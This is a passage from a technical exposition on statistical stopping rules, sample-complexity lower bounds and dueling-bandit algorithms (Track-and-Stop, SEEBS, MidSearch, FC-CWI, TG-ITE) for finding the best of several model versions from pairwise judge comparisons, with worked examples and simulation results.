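In a real run the share fluctuates, so the rules may stop earlier or later than this. The valid rules all use the same votes and differ only in the mathematics that controls the error. Lower bounds limit how early even the best rule could stop.

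The mixture rule needs nearly twice as many votes as the fixed sample of 150, but it can be used without knowing the gap. If A's share were a steady 70 per cent, it would stop after 60 votes. Molitor and colleagues found a similar advantage in simulations comparing an always-valid test with a fixed sample planned for a certain effect size. The always-valid test reduced the average sample by over 20 per cent when the true effect was 25 per cent larger than planned, and by roughly 65 to 80 per cent when it was two to three times the planned size.

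They also reanalysed a survey in which 18,021 Europeans chose between hypothetical asylum seekers. The always-valid method would have detected the effect of an applicant's reason for migrating after about 400 respondents, but it needed about 5,800 to detect an effect of coming from Syria, so no fixed sample size would suit both. Flexible stopping made the method somewhat less sensitive. At the full sample size, its intervals found 20 of 27 effects, while ordinary intervals found 24.

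### The likelihood-ratio rule in general

The same idea works for any number of options and any assumptions about the preference matrix. After each comparison, the procedure finds the matrix that best fits the answers, and its winner. It then finds the best-fitting matrix that has a different winner. It stops when the answers are sufficiently less likely under the second matrix than under the first.

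If each pair has its own preference probability, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

Λ = minimum of [sum over pairs of N(i, j) × kl(p̂(i, j), q(i, j))]

Here N(i, j) is the number of times judges have compared the pair, and the minimum is over all matrices q in the assumed class that have a different winner. The function kl is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no probabilities:

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

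It measures how quickly answers generated with probability p rule out probability q.

Suppose judges have compared each pair in the three-option example 100 times, the observed shares equal the true probabilities, and the team assumes that a Condorcet winner exists. Making B the winner only requires lowering p(A, B) from 0.60 to 0.50, which gives 100 × kl(0.60, 0.50) = 2.0. Making C the winner requires changing its results against both A and B, which gives 13.1 + 5.7, or about 19. Λ is the smaller of these two values, 2.0. The votes have practically ruled out C, so the team now needs more comparisons of A with B.

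The threshold for Λ must be higher than ln(1/δ), which is 3.0 for δ = 0.05, because the procedure chooses the best fit after seeing the answers. That fit always looks better than any explanation chosen in advance. In the comparison of A with B, the mixture rule is equivalent to a threshold of about 5.6 after 280 votes, 2.6 of which corrects for this.

Kaufmann and Koolen proved that, with a suitable threshold, the general rule keeps the probability of error to at most δ for every sampling rule. In their proof, an explanation counts as plausible if its likelihood isn't too far below that of the best fit, and the procedure stops when all plausible explanations have the same winner. With probability at least 1 − δ, the truth is plausible throughout, in which case the procedure must name the right option. The confidence-bound rule works the same way but tests each pair separately, whereas the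 likelihood ratio can combine evidence from several pairs.

A threshold that works for every problem can be higher than a particular problem needs. With Kaufmann and Koolen's general threshold, the test of A against B would stop after about 960 comparisons, later than with the simple union bound. They describe this threshold as too high by an additive term of around 10, and they derive smaller ones for finding the best option. Utility models such as Bradley–Terry have their own threshold, which Goldberger and Rudi use.

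### Near-ties and the margin ε

None of these rules is guaranteed to stop quickly when two options are nearly equal. If A's share were a steady 51 per cent, the mixture rule would need about 40,400 comparisons, 144 times as many as at 60 per cent, where A's lead is ten times as large. At an exact tie, the rule has at most probability δ of ever stopping, according to *A simple method for implementing Monte Carlo tests* (2016). For any other value of p, it eventually stops with probability one.

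A rule that never stops at an exact tie is working correctly, since neither option is better. A team that would be happy to release either version can use the (ε, δ) guarantee instead, under which an option may lose to the best one with probability up to 1/2 + ε. The confidence-bound rule changes very little: the procedure stops when some option i has

L(i, j) > 1/2 − ε for every rival j

With two options, this rule always stops. Once the interval for p(A, B) is narrower than 2ε, either its lower end is above 1/2 − ε and A is acceptable, or its upper end is below 1/2 + ε and B is acceptable. Both answers are correct when p(A, B) is within ε of one half. *Implementing Monte Carlo Tests with P-value Buckets* (2017) proves that this kind of overlap puts a fixed limit on the number of samples. The earlier result that a δ-correct procedure can't have a fixed maximum still holds, because it concerns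 naming the strictly better option.

The mixture method's interval contains all values of p for which Mₙ(p) < 1/δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the rule takes longest when the votes split evenly, and it then stops after about 1,260 comparisons. The margin also reduces the number of comparisons when there is a clear leader. If A wins a steady 60 per cent of the votes, the rule stops after 115 comparisons instead of 280, because it only has to show that p(A, B) is above 0.45.

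Another option, described by Molitor and colleagues, is to stop when the interval reaches a chosen width, whether or not it excludes one half. This suits a team that wants to report how close two versions are as well as which one to release.

The team doesn't have to fix ε in advance if it uses a confidence sequence. Suppose it runs out of money after 600 votes, 306 of them for A. The mixture interval for p(A, B) has a lower limit of about 0.44. The team can't claim that A is better, but it can release A with 95 per cent confidence that judges would prefer B no more than 56 per cent of the time.

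## Lower bounds on the number of comparisons

When A steadily wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with B, the valid stopping rules described so far need between 280 and 889 votes to choose A. A better rule might need fewer, but every δ-correct procedure needs some minimum number of votes on average, however it picks the pairs and decides when to stop. With δ = 0.05, this lower bound is about 132 votes for A against B and about 152 for the three-option example.

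### The change-of-measure argument

With δ = 0.05, a δ-correct procedure must choose A in at least 95 per cent of runs if p(A, B) is 0.60, but in at most 5 per cent if p(A, B) is 0.499, because B is then better. Its only data are wins and losses, so it can meet both requirements only if it usually collects enough comparisons to distinguish the two cases.

*On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* turns this into an inequality. Let p be the true preference matrix and q any matrix in the class with a different winner. Let E[N(i, j)] be the expected number of comparisons of i with j when p is true. Every δ-correct procedure then satisfies

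sum over pairs of E[N(i, j)] × kl(p(i, j), q(i, j)) ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ)

The left side is the average amount of evidence that the procedure collects against q. The right side equals (1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ), which is 2.65 for δ = 0.05. The proof compares how the same procedure behaves under p and under q, which is why the method is called a change of measure:

1. Let L be the logarithm of a likelihood ratio: the probability of all the answers in a run under p, divided by their probability under q.
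2. When p is true, each comparison of i with j adds kl(p(i, j), q(i, j)) to L on average, even if earlier answers determine which pair comes next. The expected value of L at the end is therefore the left side of the inequality. (This step is known as Wald's identity.)
3. Suppose the procedure names A with probability a under p and b under q. Weighting each run by exp(−L) converts probabilities under p into probabilities under q, so exp(−L) averages b/a over the runs that name A. The exponential function is convex, which implies that L averages at least ln(a/b) over those runs. By the same reasoning, it averages at least ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) over the others.
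4. Combining the two groups gives an overall average of at least a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), which is kl(a, b).
5. If A is the winner under p but not under q, δ-correctness requires a ≥ 1 − δ and b ≤ δ. So kl(a, b) is at least kl(1 − δ, δ), which equals kl(δ, 1 − δ).

### The bound for a single pair

When A and B are the only policies, the matrix that is hardest to rule out has p(A, B) just below one half. Each comparison provides, on average, kl(0.60, 0.50) = 0.0201 units of evidence against that matrix, so the procedure needs at least 2.65/0.0201 ≈ 132 comparisons.

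The earlier calculation that a majority of about 65 votes is right 95 per cent of the time is consistent with this, because it assumed that the team knew the gap was 0.10. With the gap known, the procedure only has to rule out p(A, B) = 0.40, and the bound falls to 2.65/0.0811 ≈ 33. A sequential test of the kind Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s comes close to this bound. The team stops as soon as one option leads by eight votes, which takes 37 votes on average and picks the wrong option in 3.8 per cent of runs. Most of the difference between these 37 votes and the mixture rule's 280 therefore comes from not knowing the gap.

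Accepting near-best options also lowers the bound. With ε = 0.05, A is still the only acceptable answer when p(A, B) is 0.60, but the procedure only has to rule out values below 0.45. That takes at least 59 comparisons on average instead of 132.

### The three-option example

If we add option C and assume only that a Condorcet winner exists, the procedure has to rule out two kinds of matrix, those in which B wins and those in which C wins.

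- **B wins.** B already beats C, so the only change needed is to lower p(A, B) from 0.60 to just below one half. Comparisons of A with B are the only evidence against this, and the procedure needs at least 2.65/0.0201 ≈ 132 of them.
- **C wins.** C would have to beat both A and B. Each comparison of A with C supplies 0.131 units of evidence against this, and each comparison of B with C supplies 0.057. It is therefore cheapest to compare C only with A, which takes at least 2.65/0.131 ≈ 20 comparisons.

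The total is about 152, with no comparisons of B with C. If the team instead divided its comparisons equally among the three pairs, it would need about 395 to compare A with B 132 times. It would also have compared C with each of the others 132 times, far more than necessary.

### The best division of comparisons

The same reasoning gives a formula for any matrix. Let w(i, j) be the share of comparisons that a procedure spends on a pair, so that E[N(i, j)] is w(i, j) times the expected total. The inequality must hold for every q with a different winner, including the one against which these shares supply the least evidence. No procedure can do better than to choose the shares for which this smallest amount is largest. As Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, proved for options that return numerical scores,

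expected number of comparisons ≥ T* × kl(δ, 1 − δ)

where

1/T* = max over shares w of { min over q of [sum over pairs of w(i, j) × kl(p(i, j), q(i, j))] }

Goldberger and Rudi apply the formula to pairwise comparisons and call the quantity on the right the information rate. They describe it as the value of a game in which a designer chooses the shares and an adversary then chooses the alternative that is hardest to rule out.

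Several ways of dividing the comparisons in the example show how the game works:

| Shares for A–B, A–C and B–C | Evidence per comparison against B | Evidence per comparison against C | Comparisons needed at δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.0067 | 0.0625 | 395 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.0101 | 0.0654 | 263 |
| 87%, 13%, 0% | 0.0175 | 0.0175 | 152 |
| 95%, 5%, 0% | 0.0191 | 0.0065 | 405 |

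The smaller of the two evidence figures determines the number of comparisons needed. With equal shares, evidence accumulates nine times as fast against C as against B, so most of the evidence against C is unnecessary. The best shares make the two rates equal. Raising the share for A against B further, to 95 per cent, is slightly worse than equal shares, because C then takes too long to rule out.

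When the team assumes only a Condorcet winner, the solution has a simple form. A comparison of two options is evidence only against the one that is more likely to lose, since the other would not need a better result against it to become the overall winner. The requirements for different losing options therefore don't overlap, and the lower bound is

sum over every option i except the winner of kl(δ, 1 − δ) / kl(p(i, j), 1/2)

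where j is the strongest opponent of i, meaning the option that beats i most often. Saad and colleagues give a looser version of this bound that uses only the gaps. In the example it requires 47 comparisons instead of 152.

A policy's strongest opponent may not be the Condorcet winner. If B beat C with probability 0.90, the best plan would compare C with B rather than with A. With numerical scores instead of pairwise comparisons, each sample of the best option helps distinguish it from every other option, so the bound is not a simple sum. For normally distributed scores with equal variances, Garivier and Kaufmann show that the bound is still within a factor of two of a sum of terms proportional to 1/gap².

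### How the bound grows

For small gaps, kl(1/2 + Δ, 1/2) is close to 2Δ², so the minimum number of comparisons for each losing option is roughly kl(δ, 1 − δ)/(2Δ²). Halving the gap between A and B from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the minimum for that pair from 132 to 529. At a gap of 0.01, the minimum is about 13,250. The mixture rule needed 40,400 comparisons at that gap, so at most about two thirds of those comparisons could be due to the rule rather than the difficulty of the problem.

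The dependence on δ is much weaker, because kl(δ, 1 − δ) grows only like ln(1/δ):

| δ | A–B | A–C | Total with the best shares | Total with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 87 | 13 | 101 | 262 |
| 0.05 | 132 | 20 | 152 | 395 |
| 0.01 | 224 | 34 | 258 | 671 |
| 0.001 | 342 | 53 | 395 | 1,027 |

Lowering the error rate from 0.05 to 0.001 increases the minimum number of comparisons by a factor of 2.6. Dividing the comparisons equally, instead of in the best shares, increases it by the same factor. The minimum is therefore 395 both for equal shares at an error rate of 0.05 and for the best shares at 0.001.

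Each option adds comparisons in proportion to how hard it is to rule out. Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Identification of the Generalized Condorcet Winner in Multi-dueling Bandits*, proved that on the hardest matrices in which every gap is at least Δ, the expected number of comparisons grows at least in proportion to K ln(1/δ)/Δ², where K is the number of options. This worst-case bound is not very informative about a test with one close rival and many weak ones. Al Marjani and Proutiere (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes*, make a similar criticism of worst-case bounds for tasks with several steps, where sampling everything equally often matches the worst-case bound even though it doesn't take advantage of easy problems.

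### Where adaptive choice saves comparisons

Suppose the team adds more weak options like C to the example. A beats each of them with probability 0.75, B also beats them, and no option beats them more often than A does. Each new option adds only 20 comparisons to the minimum. But under equal shares, each new option adds a pair with every existing option, and the procedure has to compare each of those pairs as often as it compares A with B.

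| Number of options | Minimum with the best shares | Minimum with equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 152 | 395 |
| 5 | 192 | 1,316 |
| 10 | 294 | 5,922 |
| 20 | 496 | about 25,000 |

With ten options, the equal plan uses about 5,790 comparisons on pairs that include at least one weak option, while the best plan uses 162. Both use 132 on A against B, because dividing the comparisons differently can't make those two easier to tell apart. The entire reduction therefore comes from the weak options, partly because the team stops comparing them with one another and partly because it needs fewer comparisons of each with A.

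The saving is smaller when there are no weak options. If A beat all nine rivals with probability 0.60 and no rival lost more heavily to another rival, the best shares would require at least 1,184 comparisons. Equal shares would still require 5,922, so the ratio falls from 20 to 5. The remaining saving comes from not comparing the rivals with one another.

With two options there is only one pair, so the only adaptive decision is when to stop. Choosing when to stop adaptively doesn't reduce the average number of comparisons by much, if at all, when the gap is unknown. When p(A, B) is 0.60, a fixed sample needs about 49.0 × ln(1/δ) votes, as δ goes to zero, for the majority to be wrong with probability δ. The lower bound for a δ-correct sequential procedure is 49.7 × ln(1/δ). For two options with numerical scores, *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* similarly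 reports that the two figures are equal if the scores are normally distributed, and that the sequential figure is higher for yes-or-no outcomes. Sequential stopping is still useful because the team doesn't know the gap and so can't set the right fixed sample size in advance.

### Track-and-Stop

The best shares depend on the preference matrix, which is what the team is trying to learn. Someone who knew the matrix could spend 87 per cent of the comparisons on A against B from the beginning, but a real procedure has to discover that this is the pair that matters. Garivier and Kaufmann proposed a method called Track-and-Stop, which estimates the shares as it goes. In their setting, where each sample returns a score for one option, it repeats four steps:

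1. Estimate every option's average score from the samples so far.
2. Calculate the shares that would be best if those estimates were correct.
3. Sample the option that is furthest behind its share. If any option has had fewer than roughly √t samples after t samples in total, sample the least-sampled one instead.
4. Stop when the general likelihood-ratio rule from the previous section allows it.

The exception in the third step protects against unlucky early samples. If the best option got a few poor scores, its calculated share could become so small that the procedure would never collect the samples needed to correct the mistake. A minimum of √t samples prevents this, and √t becomes a negligible fraction of t as t grows. The estimates then approach the true scores, and the actual shares approach the best ones.

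Garivier and Kaufmann tested Track-and-Stop on four options with success probabilities of 0.50, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.40, with δ = 0.1. It took 4,052 samples on average, while two earlier methods took 8,437 and 9,590. Most of this improvement seems to come from the stopping rule, since a simple elimination method that also used a likelihood-ratio test took only 4,516 samples.

The choice of shares mattered more in a second test, where the best option had a success probability of 0.30 and its four rivals ranged from 0.18 to 0.21. Track-and-Stop took 1,406 samples and the same elimination method took 3,078. An elimination method samples all the remaining options equally often, but the best shares of the samples were 34 per cent for the best option and 25 per cent for its closest rival.

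### What asymptotic optimality leaves out

Garivier and Kaufmann proved that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the expected number of samples under Track-and-Stop, divided by ln(1/δ), approaches T* as δ goes to zero. The lower bound divided by ln(1/δ) also approaches T*, so no δ-correct procedure can have a smaller limit. This property, called asymptotic optimality, also holds for Goldberger and Rudi's algorithm for utility models.

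Asymptotic optimality applies only as δ becomes very small, and it ignores any terms in the sample count that grow more slowly than ln(1/δ). At δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is only about 3, so the ignored terms can be larger than the ln(1/δ) term. In Garivier and Kaufmann's first test, Track-and-Stop used more than twice the lower bound of about 1,740 samples, even with a stopping threshold lower than their proof allows.

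The three-option example shows how slowly the relative difference disappears. Suppose the team already knows that it should compare A with B and A with C, but still has to prove that A is best. It applies the mixture rule to each pair with an error allowance of δ/2, and we assume the observed shares stay at their true values. At δ = 0.05, it needs about 320 comparisons of A with B and 44 of A with C, and the total of 364 is 2.4 times the lower bound. At δ = 0.000001, an error rate that few teams testing language models would need, the total is about 1,010, which is 1.3 times the lower bound of 792.

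Haddenhorst and colleagues proved that when δ stays fixed and the gap Δ shrinks, the number of comparisons must grow slightly faster than 1/Δ², by a factor of ln ln(1/Δ). This lower bound has little practical importance because, with the constant they give, it exceeds the change-of-measure bound at δ = 0.05 only when the gap is below about 10⁻¹⁵⁷.

The bound is infinite at an exact tie. If the team would accept any of the tied options, the problem needs a different analysis. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima (2025)* modifies Track-and-Stop for numerical scores when the number of tied options is known in advance. It credits Degenne and Koolen with an earlier method for when that number is unknown.

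The bound concerns the average run, which may matter more to a team with a limited budget, because a procedure with a low average can still take very long in a small share of runs. Saad and colleagues studied the number of comparisons that a procedure exceeds with probability δ, assuming only that a Condorcet winner exists. They proved that this number can be larger than the best possible average by a factor as large as the number of options, even as δ goes to zero. The main reason is that a procedure must use comparisons to find each losing option's strongest opponent, which the formula for T* treats as known.

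## Choosing comparisons without assuming utilities

The team can rule out a losing option with the fewest comparisons by comparing it with its strongest opponent. At the start, however, the team does not know which option is the winner or which opponent is strongest against each of the others. The number of comparisons needed to find out depends on how much the team assumes about the preference matrix.

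### Elimination against a pivot

If the options can be ranked, one good option can serve as a yardstick for the rest. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, built two algorithms on this idea: SEEKS, which finds the best k options, and SEEBS, which finds only the best one. Both assume strong stochastic transitivity and a second condition, the stochastic triangle inequality. Whenever i ranks above j and j above k,

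Δ(i, k) ≤ Δ(i, j) + Δ(j, k)

In words, if i is only slightly better than j, and j is only slightly better than k, then i can't be far better than k. Every Bradley–Terry matrix satisfies both conditions.

SEEBS works in rounds. Round t has a threshold α = 1/2^t and its own share of δ. Each round has three steps:

1. Run a knockout tournament to find a pivot, an option that loses to the best one by a gap of at most α/3.
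2. Compare every other remaining option with the pivot until the result is clear or the number of comparisons reaches a cap proportional to 1/α².
3. Remove the options that clearly lose to the pivot.

The best option is safe from removal because it doesn't lose to any pivot. The triangle inequality implies that an option trailing the best one by α or more must lose to the pivot by at least 2α/3, and the round collects enough comparisons to detect that gap. In the three-option example, C should be removed by the second round (α = 1/4) and B by the fourth (α = 1/16). SEEKS works similarly, but its pivot is close to the k-th best option, and it accepts options that clearly beat the pivot in addition to removing those that clearly lose to it.

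Ren and colleagues proved that, up to a constant factor, the expected number of comparisons SEEBS needs is at most

sum over all i other than the best of [1/Δ(i)²] × [ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/Δ(i))]

where Δ(i) is the gap between i and the best option. Weak options therefore cost little. For SEEKS, the bound has the logarithm of the number of options divided by δ in place of ln(1/δ). The Borda reduction can do much worse on such matrices. If every option beats those ranked below it with probability 2/3, the direct gap between the top two of ten options is 0.167, but their Borda scores differ by only 0.037.

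The matching lower bound is for Thurstone's model, which resembles Bradley–Terry but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. Under that model, every δ-correct algorithm needs a number of comparisons at least proportional to ln(1/δ) times the sum of 1/Δ(i)². SEEBS is therefore close to optimal for the hardest matrices with given gaps, but some matrices are much easier. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.51 and always beats C, while B beats C with probability 0.99. Comparing only A with B would take at least 13,250 comparisons on average. Under strong transitivity, the better of the two must also do at least as well against C. An algorithm can therefore compare both A and B with C in each round and apply the mixture rule to the rounds in which only one of them loses. Only B can lose to C in this example, so eight such rounds are enough, which takes about 1,600 comparisons.

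Ren and colleagues also tested the algorithms on votes for 12 candidates in an Irish election and on preferences among 28 web pages. Neither dataset satisfies the two assumptions, yet every run returned the correct options, as judged by Borda score. This may be partly because the removal step is safe whenever a Condorcet winner exists, since that option beats every pivot. If the assumptions fail, SEEBS may simply take longer than its bound.

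### Comparing the winner with every rival

Now suppose the team assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists. The obvious way to prove that an option is the winner is to compare it with every rival, which takes a number of comparisons proportional to

ln(1/δ) × [sum over all rivals i of 1/Δ(i*, i)²]

In the three-option example, the sum is 100 for B plus 16 for C. The hard part is finding the right candidate without first studying all K(K − 1)/2 pairs. *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games* (Maiti, Boczar and colleagues, 2023) solves this with an algorithm, MidSearch, whose total number of comparisons matches the expression above up to logarithmic factors.

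MidSearch keeps a list of candidates and a list of opponents, both of which start with all the options. It repeatedly halves the longer list. To halve the list of candidates, it does the following:

1. For each opponent, it estimates a value near the middle of the candidates' win probabilities against that opponent. A small random sample of candidates is enough for this.
2. It picks the opponent with the lowest middle value, which is one that clearly beats at least half of the candidates.
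3. It compares every candidate with this opponent and drops the half that do worst.

The Condorcet winner survives because no opponent beats it. MidSearch halves the list of opponents using the same steps with the roles reversed. When few options are left, it picks a candidate and compares it directly with every rival. If this check fails, MidSearch starts again, assuming the gaps are half as large.

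Maiti and colleagues tested MidSearch on matrices where the Condorcet winner is easy to miss. In one of them, the winner beats the second option with probability 0.55 and the rest with probability 0.60, while the second option always beats the rest. With 32 options and 170,000 comparisons, giving every pair the same number of comparisons found the winner in only 99 of 300 runs, and an earlier method designed for such problems found it in 121. MidSearch still found the winner in almost every run on similar matrices with 1,024 options and a proportionally larger budget. These runs used fixed budgets and a simplified version of the algorithm, so they don't test its δ guarantee.

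Maiti and colleagues describe their result as near-optimal for finding a Condorcet winner. Saad and colleagues point out that the lower bound matches this result only if the winner is also the strongest opponent of every other option, which is true under strong stochastic transitivity but not in general.

### Rejecting an option through any opponent

A Condorcet winner never loses to anyone in the long run, so a single clear loss to any opponent rules an option out. This can be far cheaper than a comparison with the winner. Consider four options, where W narrowly beats each of the others and X, Y and Z form a cycle of heavy defeats:

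| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| X | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Y | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Z | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

With δ = 0.05, showing that W beats each rival takes at least 13,250 comparisons per rival, or 39,750 in all. But Z beats X, X beats Y, and Y beats Z, each nine times out of ten. Someone who knew which pairs to compare would need only about 7 comparisons to establish each of these defeats, so the lower bound for the whole matrix is 22.

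Even a simple procedure that isn't given the matrix comes close to this. It compares all six pairs in rotation, applies the mixture rule to each with error allowance δ/(K − 1) = δ/3, and removes any option that clearly loses to another. If the observed shares stay at their true values, it removes X, Y and Z after about 16 comparisons of each pair, or 96 in total.

This procedure has to keep removed options as opponents. If it stopped using X after removing it, only W could still rule out Y, and that would take thousands of comparisons. In the three-option example, though, removed options are useless as opponents. An algorithm needs about 408 comparisons in total if it drops C once A has clearly beaten it, but 960 if it keeps comparing C with A and B. A good algorithm therefore has to find out which opponents are informative.

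After 96 comparisons, the team has good evidence against X, Y and Z but practically none that W beats any of them. If W actually lost to X with probability 0.51, there would be no Condorcet winner, but the procedure would probably still name W. Haddenhorst, Bengs and colleagues (2021), in *Testification of Condorcet Winners in dueling bandits*, warn that algorithms that assume a Condorcet winner exists, without checking, can name a false one and give no sign of the error. They propose testing whether a Condorcet winner exists while searching for it. Confirming that W is the Condorcet winner in this matrix would again take tens of thousands of comparisons.

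### Explore first, then verify

It is easier to check that each losing option has a strong opponent than to find those opponents. Karnin (2016), in *Verification Based Solution for Structured MAB Problems*, proposed a method that separates the two tasks:

1. **Explore.** Find a likely winner and, for each other option, an opponent that seems to beat it clearly. This step may fail fairly often.
2. **Verify.** Check with error rate δ that every other option really loses to its chosen opponent. If so, stop and name the likely winner. Otherwise, go back to exploring.

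Only verification has to meet the strict error rate δ. As δ goes to zero, the expected number of comparisons is therefore proportional to ln(1/δ) times the sum of 1/(largest losing gap)² over the losing options. This matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. Karnin concludes that at very low error rates, identifying the best option is as easy as verifying it.

At ordinary error rates, exploration can require many more comparisons than verification. Saad and colleagues point out that the number used for exploration in Karnin's bound grows at least with the square of the number of options, K. With 100 options and a 5% error rate, K² is 10,000, whereas K × ln(1/0.05) is about 300. Karnin's paper appeared at NIPS 2016, where one reviewer objected that its bounds describe the average run, while earlier methods had guarantees that hold with high probability. Several reviewers regretted the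 lack of experiments.

### FC-CWI step by step

Saad and colleagues designed an algorithm, FC-CWI, that finds strong opponents without examining every pair closely. It starts with a tentative budget of T comparisons and divides this budget among rounds. In each round, every remaining option gets an equal share of comparisons, which the algorithm uses as follows:

1. **Search for a strong opponent.** A quarter of the share goes to comparing the option with others and repeatedly discarding the opponents that look weakest. The search covers all K options, including those already removed.
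2. **Measure the loss.** Another quarter goes to new comparisons with the opponent found in the search. New data are necessary because an opponent may have come out on top partly by luck.
3. **Calculate a second score.** The remaining half goes to estimating how the option does against its harder opponents among the remaining options. If one lists its gaps from lowest to highest, the target is a value between one eighth and one quarter of the way up the list.
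4. **Remove the bottom eighth.** The total score is the second score plus the gap from step 2 if that gap is negative. The algorithm removes the eighth of the options with the lowest totals.

In the four-option matrix, accurate estimates would give X, Y and Z a total of −0.80 each. This is the sum of −0.40 against their strongest opponent and −0.40 for the second score, which is the lowest gap when so few options are left. W would score 0.01. Going from 64 options to one takes 20 rounds.

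The second score is for cases where the winner is nearly tied with one option but far ahead of most others. A search for strong opponents may then find little difference between the winner and an option that loses only narrowly. The winner's second score is still clearly positive, because it ignores the winner's few narrowest leads. Every comparison between two options has a loser or is a tie, so by a counting argument at least a quarter of the remaining options must lose to or tie with at least a quarter of the others. These options score zero or less, and the bottom eighth can therefore consist entirely of them.

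When one option is left, FC-CWI stops if the run has produced either of two certificates:

- **Elimination certificate:** in every round, even the best of the removed options had a score clearly below zero. A Condorcet winner's true score can't be negative, so it was not among those removed.
- **Direct certificate:** the last option clearly beats every other option in a separate test of up to T comparisons.

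If the algorithm has neither certificate, it doubles T and starts again. Each attempt gets a smaller part of δ than the one before, so the total error stays within the limit. The elimination certificate lets the method use few comparisons on matrices like the one above, but unlike the direct certificate, it is valid only if a Condorcet winner exists.

### The cost of finding strong opponents

A losing option may have one very strong opponent and many moderately strong ones. The strongest is the cheapest to use as evidence but the hardest to find. Let d be the gap by which an option loses to its s-th strongest opponent. Up to logarithmic factors, using one of its s strongest opponents has two costs:

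- **exploration**, K/(s × d²) comparisons to find such an opponent among K options;
- **certification**, ln(1/δ)/d² comparisons to confirm that it wins.

Suppose an option in a set of 100 loses to 25 opponents by 0.2 or more, and to one of them by 0.4. If we ignore constant factors, finding that one opponent takes 100/0.16 = 625 comparisons, and certifying the loss with δ = 0.05 takes another 19. Finding any one of the 25 takes 100 comparisons, and certifying the loss takes another 75. Searching for the strongest opponent takes fewer comparisons in total only when δ is below about 10⁻¹².

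Saad and colleagues proved that FC-CWI automatically makes the best trade-off for each option. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of comparisons it uses is, up to logarithmic factors, the smaller of two amounts. The first is the number needed to compare the winner with every rival. The second is the total number needed to explore and certify all the options, plus ln(1/δ) times the number needed to explore the hardest option.

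Their lower bounds show that exploration is unavoidable. Starting from any matrix without ties, they rearrange the sizes of the gaps so that an algorithm can't predict where each option's strong opponents are. On at least one arrangement, every δ-correct algorithm has a probability of at least δ of needing about as many comparisons as exploration and certification require. The hard arrangement can depend on the algorithm, so a particular matrix may be easier for some algorithms. Rearranging the gaps doesn't change which option beats which, so the same bound applies when the options have a clear ranking, unless one also assumes something about the sizes of the gaps, as strong stochastic transitivity does.

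The extra term for the hardest option explains why guarantees for the average run and for nearly all runs can differ. Suppose a search finds a strong opponent nine times out of ten, and a procedure repeats it after each failure. The average number of searches is 1.1, but the procedure must allow for six to succeed with probability 0.999999. These rare repeats add little to the average number of comparisons, so in the average guarantee ln(1/δ) multiplies only the number needed for certification. A limit that holds with probability 1 − δ has to include the repeats, but only for the hardest option, because several searches are unlikely to keep failing in the same run.

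### How the methods compare in simulations

Saad and colleagues compared FC-CWI with MidSearch and Karnin's explore-then-verify method on artificial matrices. Some pairs of losing options had a large gap, and the rest were tied. With 64 options, δ = 0.1 and large gaps in 30 per cent of these pairs, FC-CWI needed fewer comparisons than MidSearch for gap sizes from 0.20 to 0.45. Explore-then-verify improved as the gaps grew and was sometimes competitive. In a second test, with 100 to 900 options, the number of comparisons grew most slowly for FC-CWI and much faster for explore-then-verify.

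They give exact figures for a matrix of 128 options, where the winner leads every rival by at least 0.05 and a fifth of the pairs of losing options have a gap of 0.30:

| Method | Median number of comparisons | 90 per cent of runs stayed below |
|---|---|---|
| FC-CWI | 1.95 million | 2.14 million |
| Explore-then-verify | 4.00 million | 4.03 million |
| MidSearch | 8.42 million | 8.75 million |

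No method made an error in ten runs, but that is weak evidence that the methods stay within the 10 per cent error limit. A method with an error rate of exactly 10 per cent would have about a 35 per cent chance of making no errors in ten runs. Saad and colleagues also tuned one numerical constant for each method on this matrix. The proof for FC-CWI holds only if its constant is above a certain value, which they didn't calculate, so the guarantee may not cover the tuned version.

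All three figures are high for this matrix. The simple procedure, which compares all 8,128 pairs in rotation, would need about 48 comparisons per pair, or 390,000 in total, which is a fifth of what FC-CWI used. This assumes that the mixture rule has an error allowance of δ/127 for each pair and that the observed shares stay at their true values. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of options, so FC-CWI should eventually need fewer comparisons than the simple procedure, but 128 options don't seem to be enough. The simple procedure is probably the better choice for a team with five model versions.

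Saad and colleagues also tried a Bradley–Terry matrix with 200 options, in which neighbouring utilities differed by 0.05. FC-CWI took about 840,000 comparisons on average, while MidSearch took about 5.3 million and reached the limit of 7 million in one of five runs. Under this model, the winner is every other option's strongest opponent, so the two bounds have the same main terms. The difference must therefore come from constants and logarithmic factors.

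### The tree-guided method

*Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, from June 2026, presents TG-ITE, a simpler method that assumes a Condorcet winner exists and no two options are exactly tied. The other options may still form cycles.

Its basic tool is a knockout tournament. In each match, the algorithm compares two options until one is clearly ahead, using a confidence bound that is valid after every comparison, and then eliminates the loser. If the Condorcet winner takes part, it plays at most one match per round, and the tournament returns it if it wins those matches, even if matches between other options are decided wrongly. Later rounds have smaller error allowances, so each match needs more comparisons, but each round has half as many matches as the one before. The total number of comparisons therefore grows in proportion to the number of options.

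TG-ITE arranges the matches as a tree. With eight options, it goes through these steps:

1. Choose any option as the first champion and match it against one other option.
2. Hold a match between two new options, whose winner plays the champion.
3. Hold a knockout among the last four options, whose winner plays the champion.

In general, each new group is twice as large as the last. Half of δ is split among the knockouts in proportion to group size, and the other half is split equally among the matches against the champion. The Condorcet winner either starts as champion or wins its group's knockout, and it then beats every later challenger, unless a match picks the wrong winner.

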